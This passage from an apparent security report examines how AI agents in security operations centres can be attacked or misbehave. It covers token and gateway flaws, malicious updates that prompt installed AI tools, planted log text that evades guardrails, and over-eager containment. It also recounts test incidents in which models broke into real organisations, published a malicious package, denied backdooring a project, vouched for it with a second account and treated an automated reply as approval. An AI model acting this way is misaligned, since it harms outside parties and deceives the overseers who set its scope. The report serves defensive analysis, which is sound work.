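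Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of the risk to a SOC, because an investigating agent visits addresses that an intruder used and may own, not a random sample of pages. One of the sites in Google's study sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Its owner probably wanted to punish unwelcome visitors, but an intruder could use the same kind of page to stall an agent investigating him.

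## What do the agent's connections and credentials expose?

Planted text works only if it misleads the model. An attacker can avoid that uncertainty by targeting the ordinary software around the model, which stores the agent's keys, transmits its requests and controls who can view its activity.

The agent that investigated the password spray searches the SIEM by presenting an access token, a string of characters that shows it has permission. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.) Anyone who copies the string can usually use it until it expires. The agent's searches may pass through an MCP server that stores tokens of its own. The product also streams the agent's progress to the analyst's browser. The agent may save notes for later cases, and its vendor's updates often install automatically. A flaw in any of these parts can expose the customer even if the model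 refuses every planted instruction.

### Watching another company's agent

The clearest example is CVE-2026-32173, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, and SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) This is an operations agent, so it resembles AIOpsDoom's targets more than a SOC's triage agent. Microsoft says customers can use it to automate anything they do with Azure's command-line tool. *Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026) describes how it picks up alerts, investigates them and makes repairs where it can, without waiting for a person.

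The agent sent a live record of its work through a gateway on Microsoft's servers. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave, found that a stranger could connect to it, according to a news report carried by longform.social. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker opened a free Azure account, which let him obtain a genuine access token.
2. He worked out the web address of another company's agent, which followed a predictable pattern.
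3. He connected to the gateway and presented his token. The gateway checked that the token was valid, but not that its holder belonged to the company that owned the agent.
4. The gateway then sent him the agent's activity as it happened, including the staff's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and the results.

The token proved only that the visitor had an account with Microsoft, but the gateway accepted it as permission to listen, so anyone with such an account could listen.

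PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* reports that about 15 lines of Python were enough to eavesdrop on the agent. PointGuard, which sells AI security products, adds that Enclave's researchers saw an agent return deployment credentials for working web applications. Such credentials normally let their holder publish a new version of an application, so an eavesdropper could have replaced the software the agent managed.

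The catalogue entry, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The attacker needed no privileges in the victim's systems, and nobody at the victim's company had to click on anything. For impact, the score counts only what the attacker could read directly through the flaw and includes no ability to change or disrupt anything. An otherwise identical flaw that also gave the attacker full power to change data would score 10 under the same formula. The stolen credentials might have let the attacker change some data in a second step, but the score doesn't include that.

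Microsoft published the entry on 2 April 2026, and Enclave released its account on 20 April. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment on 3 April, the day after publication. Customers would probably have had trouble detecting any eavesdropping, because someone who only listened to Microsoft's gateway did not need to touch their systems.

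It is also unclear how long the gateway was open to strangers. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 10 March, the day the agent became generally available. Microsoft may therefore have known about the flaw at launch, although companies sometimes reserve numbers before they have a use for them.

In August, Microsoft disclosed a second flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-62830. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) lists a score of 9.9 and gives the cause as missing authorisation, meaning the software failed to check whether a user was allowed to do something. This time the attacker needed a low-privilege account, but could then read and change data and disrupt the service. The entry doesn't explain how the attacker could do this.

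### Why the same mistake exposes more

Web services often fail to check whether a logged-in user should see a particular page. If that page is an invoice, the wrong user sees one invoice. The Azure agent, however, could draw on source code, logs, performance measurements and incident tickets, so its activity combined material that a company usually keeps in several systems with separate permissions.

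An attacker who eavesdrops on an agent can also see it decide which server is failing, look up what that server connects to and explain its reasoning. This saves the attacker some of the work of searching stolen logs for the few lines that matter. If a command prints a password in its results, the stream includes that too.

A similar flaw in a security agent would let an intruder watch the investigation into his own activity, which he normally can't do. Seeing the verdict helped Canale's adaptive attacker against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite but brought no further success against Gemini 4. An intruder could also benefit from the stream without fooling the model. If he reads that the agent has just recommended isolating the laptop he is using, he can move to another machine first.

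The agent's memory prolongs the exposure. Flash, one of the two designs that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, uses lessons from past failures, and a SOC agent might likewise store a note that a certain address belongs to a hired security tester. An attacker who can read this memory gets a summary of how the company investigates intrusions. If he can also write to it, he can add his own address to the list of harmless ones, and the agent may still treat that address as harmless months later, when nobody remembers where the note came from. These risks are inferred from the design rather than from a documented case in a SOC.

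### Tool servers with ordinary bugs

Splunk makes a widely used SIEM and an MCP server that lets agents work with it. In April 2026, Splunk (2026) disclosed that versions of this server before 1.0.3 exposed users' session and authorisation tokens in readable form in Splunk's internal logs. The flaw, CVE-2026-20205, had a severity score of 7.2.

By default, only administrators can search those logs, so to read the tokens an outsider would first need an administrator's account, another account with unusually high permissions, or access to the log files on the server. But a SOC might connect its agent to Splunk with an administrator's token, much as the Velociraptor bridge's instructions have users create an administrator key. The agent could then search the internal logs. Planted text might get it to find other people's tokens with its normal log searches, if the model followed that text. Splunk's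 advisory doesn't describe this attack.

The thief would still need a way to get the tokens out. In June, Splunk disclosed a flaw in a separate product, the AI Toolkit, that could have helped. The toolkit's default settings did not restrict an AI agent's outgoing requests to approved websites, so a user with few privileges could make the toolkit contact a server he controlled and possibly send it data. The flaw, CVE-2026-20265, received a severity score of only 4.3, but each flaw is scored separately, and a minor flaw that lets data out becomes more serious when another exposes tokens. An attacker could combine the two only at a company that ran vulnerable versions of both products and gave the agent access to both.

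In August, Splunk released another set of fixes, for multiple flaws in five add-on products, including the MCP server and the AI Toolkit. The most serious flaw scored 9.1, but it may have been in one of the other three products.

Azure MCP Server, Microsoft's general tool server for Azure, had a flaw closer to the confused deputy. According to GCVE's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker who already had an account could use the flaw, CVE-2026-26118, to gain higher privileges through server-side request forgery, which makes a server send a request the attacker chooses. Other systems may trust that request more than they would trust the attacker because it comes from the server. Azure MCP Server is not a security product, but a SOC agent that works with Azure might well use it.

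### Old bugs and false labels

An agent can also make an old bug easier to reach. *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Sean Park of Trend Micro, describes a ready-made MCP server for the Postgres database that was advertised as read-only. The package still contained a bug, publicly disclosed more than a year earlier, that made it possible to bypass this restriction. Trend Micro reported the bug in January 2026 to Docker, which distributed the package on its website, and the package disappeared from the site soon afterwards.

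The attacker can't reach the database, but he can submit a customer support ticket with instructions to enter the sequence that triggers the bug. An agent that reads the ticket might follow those instructions and send the sequence to the vulnerable software, whereas a person asking the database ordinary questions would be very unlikely to type it.

Park seems right about this mechanism, but he overstates how often it would work. He writes that an agent will issue whatever database commands a ticket describes, but the models in the earlier experiments often refused such instructions. As evidence that the package was widely used, he cites its more than 100,000 downloads. One company's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times, so the figure doesn't show how many agents are at risk.

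The case matters to SOCs because many of them rely on the same promise of "read-only" access. That may mean that the agent's account has no permission to change anything, or that it has permission but the tool server blocks attempts to use it. In the second case, a bug in the tool server can let the agent use the account's full permissions. mgreen27's Velociraptor bridge has a similar weakness because it holds an administrator key and relies on safety switches to limit how the key is used.

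Criminals have already attacked the software around agents, though the best-documented cases don't involve security products. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that since April 2025 many attackers, including the operators of the Cerber ransomware, have exploited CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the agent-building platform Langflow. The flaw let them run their own code, and they used it to gain lasting access, steal credentials and install malware.

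In another case, users gave an attacker access to their email by installing a malicious tool, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a bug. Postmark, an email delivery service, offers an MCP server that lets agents use its service. In the third quarter of 2025, somebody published an imitation called postmark-mcp, which also forwarded users' emails to the attacker. The copying happened inside the tool server, so even a perfectly cautious model would have had little chance of detecting it.

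### Malicious updates that call an agent

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The affected product was its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the system that built the extension held a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add the malicious code to the extension's public source code on GitHub, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

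The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent on the developer's machine, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. It failed because of a syntax error. AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

Customers escaped harm because of the attacker's mistake. The code had already gone through the release process and reached customers under Amazon's name, and AWS doesn't credit any safeguard with stopping it in its bulletin. A working version could have used an agent that the customer had already installed, logged in and given permissions.

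The method has advantages over ordinary malware. The attacker can describe what he wants in plain language instead of writing code for every kind of machine, and the agent can look around and adapt. The instructions may also look harmless to a scanner that searches for malicious code. However, the agent may refuse to follow them.

In early 2026, attackers used the same approach in the Visual Studio Code extension of Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. They put a malicious version on OpenVSX, a marketplace for such extensions. According to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), that version tried to run various AI tools on the user's machine with a prompt to collect sensitive information and publish it through GitHub. The case has the identifier CVE-2026-28353 and the maximum severity score of 10.

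The public records disagree about which versions were malicious. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only version 1.8.12 and reports that nobody had identified others. GCVE's entry, which draws on Google's open-source security team, describes the attackers refining the code in version 1.8.13. A company that searched its machines only for 1.8.12 could have missed 1.8.13.

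The Trivy attack shows that attackers can use a security tool to reach other targets. The scanner had no AI agent for the attackers to mislead. They used its good reputation to get onto developers' machines, then tried to use any coding agents they found there.

An attacker can sometimes reach a coding agent's user without compromising any vendor. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* described a flaw in the software underlying Amazon Q. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reported that the security company Wiz found attackers could use this to steal cloud credentials. Developers routinely agree to trust projects, often before reading the files, so the prompt offers limited protection.

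### The claim about 90 organisations

Some press coverage has wrongly claimed that attackers hijacked "AI security tools" at more than 90 organisations in 2025. The number comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, which describes a different kind of tool. A hijacking on that scale would be by far the largest known attack on the kind of agent a SOC uses.

In August 2025, attackers uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. The malicious code prompted command-line AI tools that victims had already installed, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login secrets and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code. The AI tools were general-purpose assistants, and CrowdStrike's report doesn't say that any of them triaged alerts or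 controlled a security product.

The description became less specific as it spread. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that adversaries had exploited "legitimate GenAI tools" at more than 90 organisations, but did not say what the tools were for. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, similarly described them as manipulated generative AI tools. Neither the report nor that sentence in the press release supports calling them "security" tools.

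The 90 organisations in the report are CrowdStrike customers whose systems ran the malicious code, which doesn't prove that an AI tool followed the code's instructions. Some customers may not have had such a tool installed, and some tools may have refused. The press release's "exploited" is therefore stronger than the report's account. But CrowdStrike counted only its own customers, so the total number of organisations that ran the code was probably higher.

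CrowdStrike reports much less about attacks on AI in security work. It mentions one case, a phishing email with hidden text meant to confuse an AI filter, and says such techniques have not yet worked consistently at scale.

The Nx attack is still a warning for SOCs, because the malware was already running on the victim's machine and could use the AI tools there by prompting them, without breaking into them. An analyst's workstation may have a similar command-line agent, connected through MCP to the company's SIEM and EDR. Malware on that workstation could prompt the agent to list the machines the SOC is investigating or to close an alert, and the security products would receive the requests with the agent's valid credentials.

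## What goes wrong when the agent acts too fast or beyond its brief?

If an agent in a security tool has permission to act, a small error rate can cause harm even if nobody has planted text for it to read, stolen its key or tampered with its software.

### Ten real attacks in 10,000 alerts

In an invented example, a large company's security products raise 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of which record real attacks. An agent investigates every alert. When it judges that an alert records a real attack, it isolates the machine, locks the account or blocks the address. It catches 95% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts.

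The agent then contains about 9.5 real targets a day (95% of 10) and about 100 harmless ones (1% of 9,990). It classifies about 99% of the alerts correctly, but 91% of the roughly 109 targets it contains are harmless. Each could be an employee who can't log in or a server that customers can't reach.

If a share r of alerts is real, and the agent flags a share s of the real ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of contained targets that are real is rs / (rs + (1 − r)f). This is 8.7% in the example. Catching all 10 attacks would raise it only to 9.1%, while cutting the share of harmless alerts that are flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

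Most SOCs are much smaller than this one. The median SOC in Kohgadai's data received about 100 alerts a day. At the same rates, an agent there would make one wrong containment a day and catch a real attack every ten or eleven days. The 1% rate may also be too low. In Canale's simulation, the two Gemini models left about a tenth of the false alarms open, although leaving an alert open requires less certainty than isolating a machine.

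An analyst could approve each containment, but at five minutes each, 109 requests would take about nine hours, which is longer than a shift. The agent has still removed 99% of the work, because checking all 10,000 alerts at that pace would take 833 hours. But the analyst would spend those nine hours mostly rejecting requests, while any real intruder whose request is near the back of the queue stays active. Review will probably become less thorough. The analyst may start to spend thirty seconds on each request, or a manager may let the agent act alone on the kinds of alert that seem safest.

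### Agents that contain too much

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests how often real models contain the wrong target, using a simulated intrusion that advances while the agent investigates. The attacker sends a phishing email, logs in with the stolen password, moves to another machine, opens data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, limited to moves the scenario allows. The agent has 15 steps, and at each one it can search the logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit a report. Barnes scored containment by the agent's actions, regardless of what it wrote in its report.

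Four models each played 40 episodes:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 | 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 | 39% |

Between 45% and 82.5% of episodes included at least one wrong containment. Barnes calls this the false positive rate, but it isn't comparable with the 1% in the invented example. Every episode contained a real attack, so OpenSec doesn't measure how often an agent acts on a harmless alert. The models found the real threat whenever they acted, and their mistakes were containing additional targets, roughly four for every ten correct containments.

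Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and had fewer episodes with a mistake. Much of that advantage comes from the 15 episodes in which Sonnet contained nothing. When it did act, it hit a wrong target in 18 of 25 episodes (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. OpenSec's scoring doesn't penalise an agent for letting the attack continue, so it may rate a cautious model more favourably than the company under attack would.

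The value of acting at step four depends on how fast the attacker is. The criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's figures took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, which leaves little time to investigate. AI attackers can be much slower over a whole operation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had two OpenAI models attack a hardened simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of the target Windows systems. The network had automated endpoint protection but no SOC. A few extra minutes of checking would matter little in an attack that long, provided the defenders noticed it.

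OpenSec has other limits. Barnes didn't test human analysts on the same episodes, so we don't know whether they would do better. The prompt listed every containment tool with usage examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. With 40 episodes per model, each rate could be off by about 12 to 15 percentage points. All four models are from 2025. But the tendency to act without enough reason also appeared in Shah's LogJack experiment, where some models issued dangerous commands after reading harmless logs.

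The most worrying result is that in 46% to 62% of containments, the agent had not first fetched trusted evidence about the target. Barnes also tried to train a small Qwen model to check first, with no clear success. The trained model still contained a wrong target in 70% of episodes.

### Faked evidence that locks out the owner

In most of the attacks described so far, the intruder wants the agent to overlook him. If agents are too quick to contain threats, he can also benefit from causing a false alarm. He picks a system the company depends on, such as the backup server, and plants evidence that it has been compromised. The agent then harms the company by containing that system.

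Each of the three containment tools in OpenSec suggests a way to do this:

- To get an account locked, the attacker repeatedly tries to log in as the finance director from unfamiliar addresses. He needs her username but not her password.
- To get a domain blocked, he sends phishing emails that link to an important supplier's real website as well as to his own.
- To get a server isolated, he connects to it again and again from a laptop he has already infected, so that the logs make the server look like his next stop.

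The attacker can do all of this without writing any text addressed to a model. The log entries accurately record what the attacker did, but the agent wrongly treats them as proof against the target. Taking the machine's name from the original alert instead of the agent's summary would have helped in LevelBlue's test, but it would not help here because the alert itself names the machine the attacker chose.

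The first method is older than AI agents. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anybody who knows a username can deliberately lock out its owner. An agent gives the attacker more options because it can act on many kinds of evidence and cut off many kinds of target.

Planted text can also help an attacker get a chosen target contained, and OpenSec partly measured this. Every scenario included text meant to steer the agent's use of its tools, and Barnes counted a violation when the agent used a name, such as that of a machine or domain, that appeared only in that text. Obvious orders caused violations in 0–7% of cases, and complex or multilingual texts in 0–10%. Text that fitted the security context caused them in 15–25%, depending on the model. These rates probably overestimate how often an attacker would succeed, because a harmless search for the planted name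 also counted as a violation.

The planted text doesn't explain most of the over-containment, at least for GPT-5.2. If Barnes calculated the model's violation rates as shares of all 40 episodes, they correspond to at most 13 episodes. At least 20 of the model's 33 episodes with a wrong containment would then have involved no name copied from the planted text. However, the planted text might have made the agent quicker to contain things in general, and Barnes ran no episodes without it.

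This kind of attack suits extortion and sabotage much better than an intrusion meant to stay hidden for months, because it draws attention to the incident. A criminal gang about to encrypt a company's files could first get the agent to lock the responders' accounts, so that nobody can log in to stop the encryption. There appears to be no published case of intruders doing this to an AI agent in a working SOC.

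### What a security product did in 78 minutes

The most damaging recent accident with a security product happened on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows version of Falcon, its EDR software. No AI agent or attacker was involved. A detection rule in the update used a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value, because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a single error can stop the whole machine.

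CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Withdrawing the update did not fix machines that could no longer start, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

The update had passed CrowdStrike's automated checks, which contained a bug, and went out to everyone at once. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software still received it, because the delay didn't cover this type of update. Security companies have good reasons to move fast, since a detection rule that arrives a week late may be useless, but the fast channel they use for these rules, with its deep access to customers' systems, also delivered the fault.

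An agent that isolates one laptop is far less dangerous than this. The laptop keeps running, and EDR software usually maintains its own connection so that staff can undo the isolation remotely. The comparison is closer for an agent that can send commands to every machine, as the Velociraptor bridges allow, or if thousands of companies use the same vendor's agent. If an update to a popular program happened to resemble malware, agents built on the same model with the same instructions might all misjudge it on the same morning. This is an inference from how vendors sell these products, and no such event is known.

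### Hired attackers that left their scope

Security teams also use agents to attack. Companies have long paid testers to break into their systems within an agreed scope, which is the list of systems the testers may touch. AI agents now do some of this work, and AI developers use similar exercises to measure new models' skill. In one common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

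Several agents acted outside their scope in 2026. The best-documented cases come from evaluations, not from agents working in a SOC, and the testers had usually switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks in the public versions.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

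In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, but found a real company with the same name on the internet. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

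The remaining case involved Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work. The model read that employees of its fictional target installed a particular Python package, but no package with that name existed. It wrote a malicious one under that name and published it on the public repository PyPI. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it.

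Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that download new packages to check them for malware. One company's automated scanner, though built to handle hostile code, exposed its credentials while installing the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a duplicate network address, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but the test software had no way to exit. The model then found an outside organisation's machine, used a password it discovered there to become administrator, and changed settings to make access easier.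 A working exit might have prevented the attack.

Other developers have had similar trouble. Kumari says in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed rogue or unwanted agent behaviour.

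### A malicious contribution and a false reviewer

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's August *Incident Report* says that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of an exercise.

The worst sequence lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A Mythos 5 agent was looking for a way into a simulated company network. It found a real open-source project whose name matched a word in the exercise, and wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulation would install that project's next version. It submitted a working bug fix with malware hidden inside. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the project history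 it had submitted, and used a second account to vouch for the code. The maintainer rejected the contribution.

The agent also put instructions for AI coding and triage agents in an invisible comment on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. Attackers use the same method against a SOC's agents.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Hacker News warns that these are counts, not rates, because most of the actions came from one agent and the two models may not have faced the same conditions. Counting runs instead of actions keeps that one agent from skewing the comparison. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. The gap is still large, but different conditions may have contributed to it.

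AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison said that open internet access combined with disabled classifiers made the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

### Misconfiguration or the model's own choice

A bad setup explains how these agents reached real victims, but it doesn't settle why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

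The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during the PyPI attack, without context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence, but during the task it nearly always explained it away or ignored the question of whether the systems were real.

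The researchers also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the attack, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live and on the public internet stopped the upload in every replay. In 22% of those replays, the model looked for a simulated way to achieve the same goal.

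The research model that had stopped by itself in July continued the attack on most attempts when Anthropic replayed its run. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its victim was a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

Comparing models in the same situation is another way to separate the two causes, because any fault in the setup is the same for all of them. Anthropic did this for the AISI incident. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is strong evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't show how often the other models would get into such a situation, because each started from a history that Mythos 5 had written.

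AISI's follow-up in October supports the same conclusion. According to The Indian Express, researchers repeatedly edited the summary of past work that Mythos 5 was using, to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, and the model often attacked after agreeing that doing so would be harmful.

The setup still had a large effect. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the intended limits. Anthropic didn't specify which systems were in scope in any of its four prompts. When it inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one step of its own work followed the reminder, in 40% when three steps did, and in none without a reminder.

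This result matters for a SOC, where an agent may read its limits once and then run dozens of searches. Anthropic tested reminders given mid-task, and a model may give more weight to rules in its permanent instructions. But the decline was steep enough that a company shouldn't assume an agent that reads a rule at the start of a long investigation will still follow it at the end.

Cutting the models off from the internet would have prevented every real break-in that Anthropic reported, whatever the models were inclined to do. But isolation is hard to get right, as AISI's test of the hardened network showed. A router fault let the model disguise its connections as internal ones, which gave it a better starting position than the designers intended. A SOC also can't fully isolate its agent, because the agent's job is to work on the company's live systems.

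### When the agent asks first

AISI's next test, run before GPT-6 Astra's public release, gave the model a security exercise entirely in simulation, again with the classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities, deceived simulated developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

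Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person had probably not written the reply. A SOC could make the same mistake if its playbook automatically approves a containment when nobody answers within ten minutes. The log would show a request and an approval that no analyst had seen.

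The 29.2% comes from one demanding setup. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model proposed the forbidden attack after AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts. A model given a record of failures has more reason to look for another route than one starting fresh. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

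Astra did much better in OpenAI's own tests. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures would expect Astra to stay in scope, even though it did worst of the three models in AISI's tests. Both sets of results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations, but neither test put a model in charge of a SOC's tools.

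METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, studied agents that four large developers use for ordinary work inside their own companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their test environments, gave themselves higher privileges, invented results or tried to cover their tracks. We can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed, and it could be tiny. But in a SOC, an agent that invents a result can leave an intrusion uninvestigated, and one that raises its own privileges may do so in the system that is supposed to detect unauthorized privilege changes.

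## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A company can try to stop instructions planted in logs from causing harm by filtering or masking the text before the model reads it, choosing a model that resists such instructions, limiting the form of the model's answer, or limiting what the agent may do. Filters are probably the easiest to add, but they did badly in most of the tests on logs.

### Filters that miss text inside a log

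A guardrail is a separate filter that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. In LogJack, Shah sent everything the agents read to guardrails from three cloud companies and one open-source project. The guardrails recorded their results but blocked nothing, so they didn't affect the agents' behaviour. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged only one of the 32 attack texts, one that openly announced a system override. Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it never checked the logs. ProtectAI's open-source classifier flagged one attack and one harmless text.

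Shah reports that the guardrails did detect the same texts when he presented them without the surrounding log, though he gives no counts. He thinks, plausibly, that the developers trained these filters on blunt orders, and that timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted order look like ordinary operations. A company that tests a guardrail by pasting in only the attack text could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for attacks inside its logs. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that guardrail bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme.

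The filters that Pasquini and colleagues tried against AIOpsDoom did little better. Microsoft's and Meta's filters missed all the planted text, and DataSentinel, a research model trained against an adaptive attacker, caught 15% of it. None of the three flagged any clean text. DataSentinel is too weak to block the attack reliably, but it might help detect it, because AIOpsDoom plants its text many times. If DataSentinel's chance of missing each line were independent, it would flag at least one of 20 planted lines 96% of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰). The true figure is probably lower, since the planted lines are similar and the filter may miss them all for the same reason.

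Gazani and colleagues compared two kinds of filter on their 20 poisoned alerts. Pattern-matching rules in the SIEM caught three, while the model's check of its own input and output caught 18. This self-check requires two extra model calls per alert, one for the input and one for the output. The results include no clean alerts, so they don't show how often the self-check would block them. When it blocks a text, the system sends the SIEM a high-severity alert with the attacker's address, a feature worth copying because a failed attempt then exposes the intruder.

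An attacker can evade a filter that matches the text of commands by writing the same command differently. A cover story is even harder to filter because it may contain no command.

### How well the newest models resist

AI developers now publish prompt-injection results for their models, but the tests differ in how hard the attacker tries. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the prompt-injection comparison from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes.

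OpenAI used a different kind of attacker, a model called GPT-Red that it trained to find successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In an older test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat reports the Claude Opus 4.6 results from a system card published in February 2026.

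| Model and test | Did the attacker adapt? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, shared benchmark | Apparently not | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, shared benchmark | Apparently not | 0.5% in one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark, shared benchmark | Apparently not | 16.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shared benchmark | Apparently not | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
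| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Yes, through training | 3.77% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Yes | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Not stated | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop | Not stated | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |

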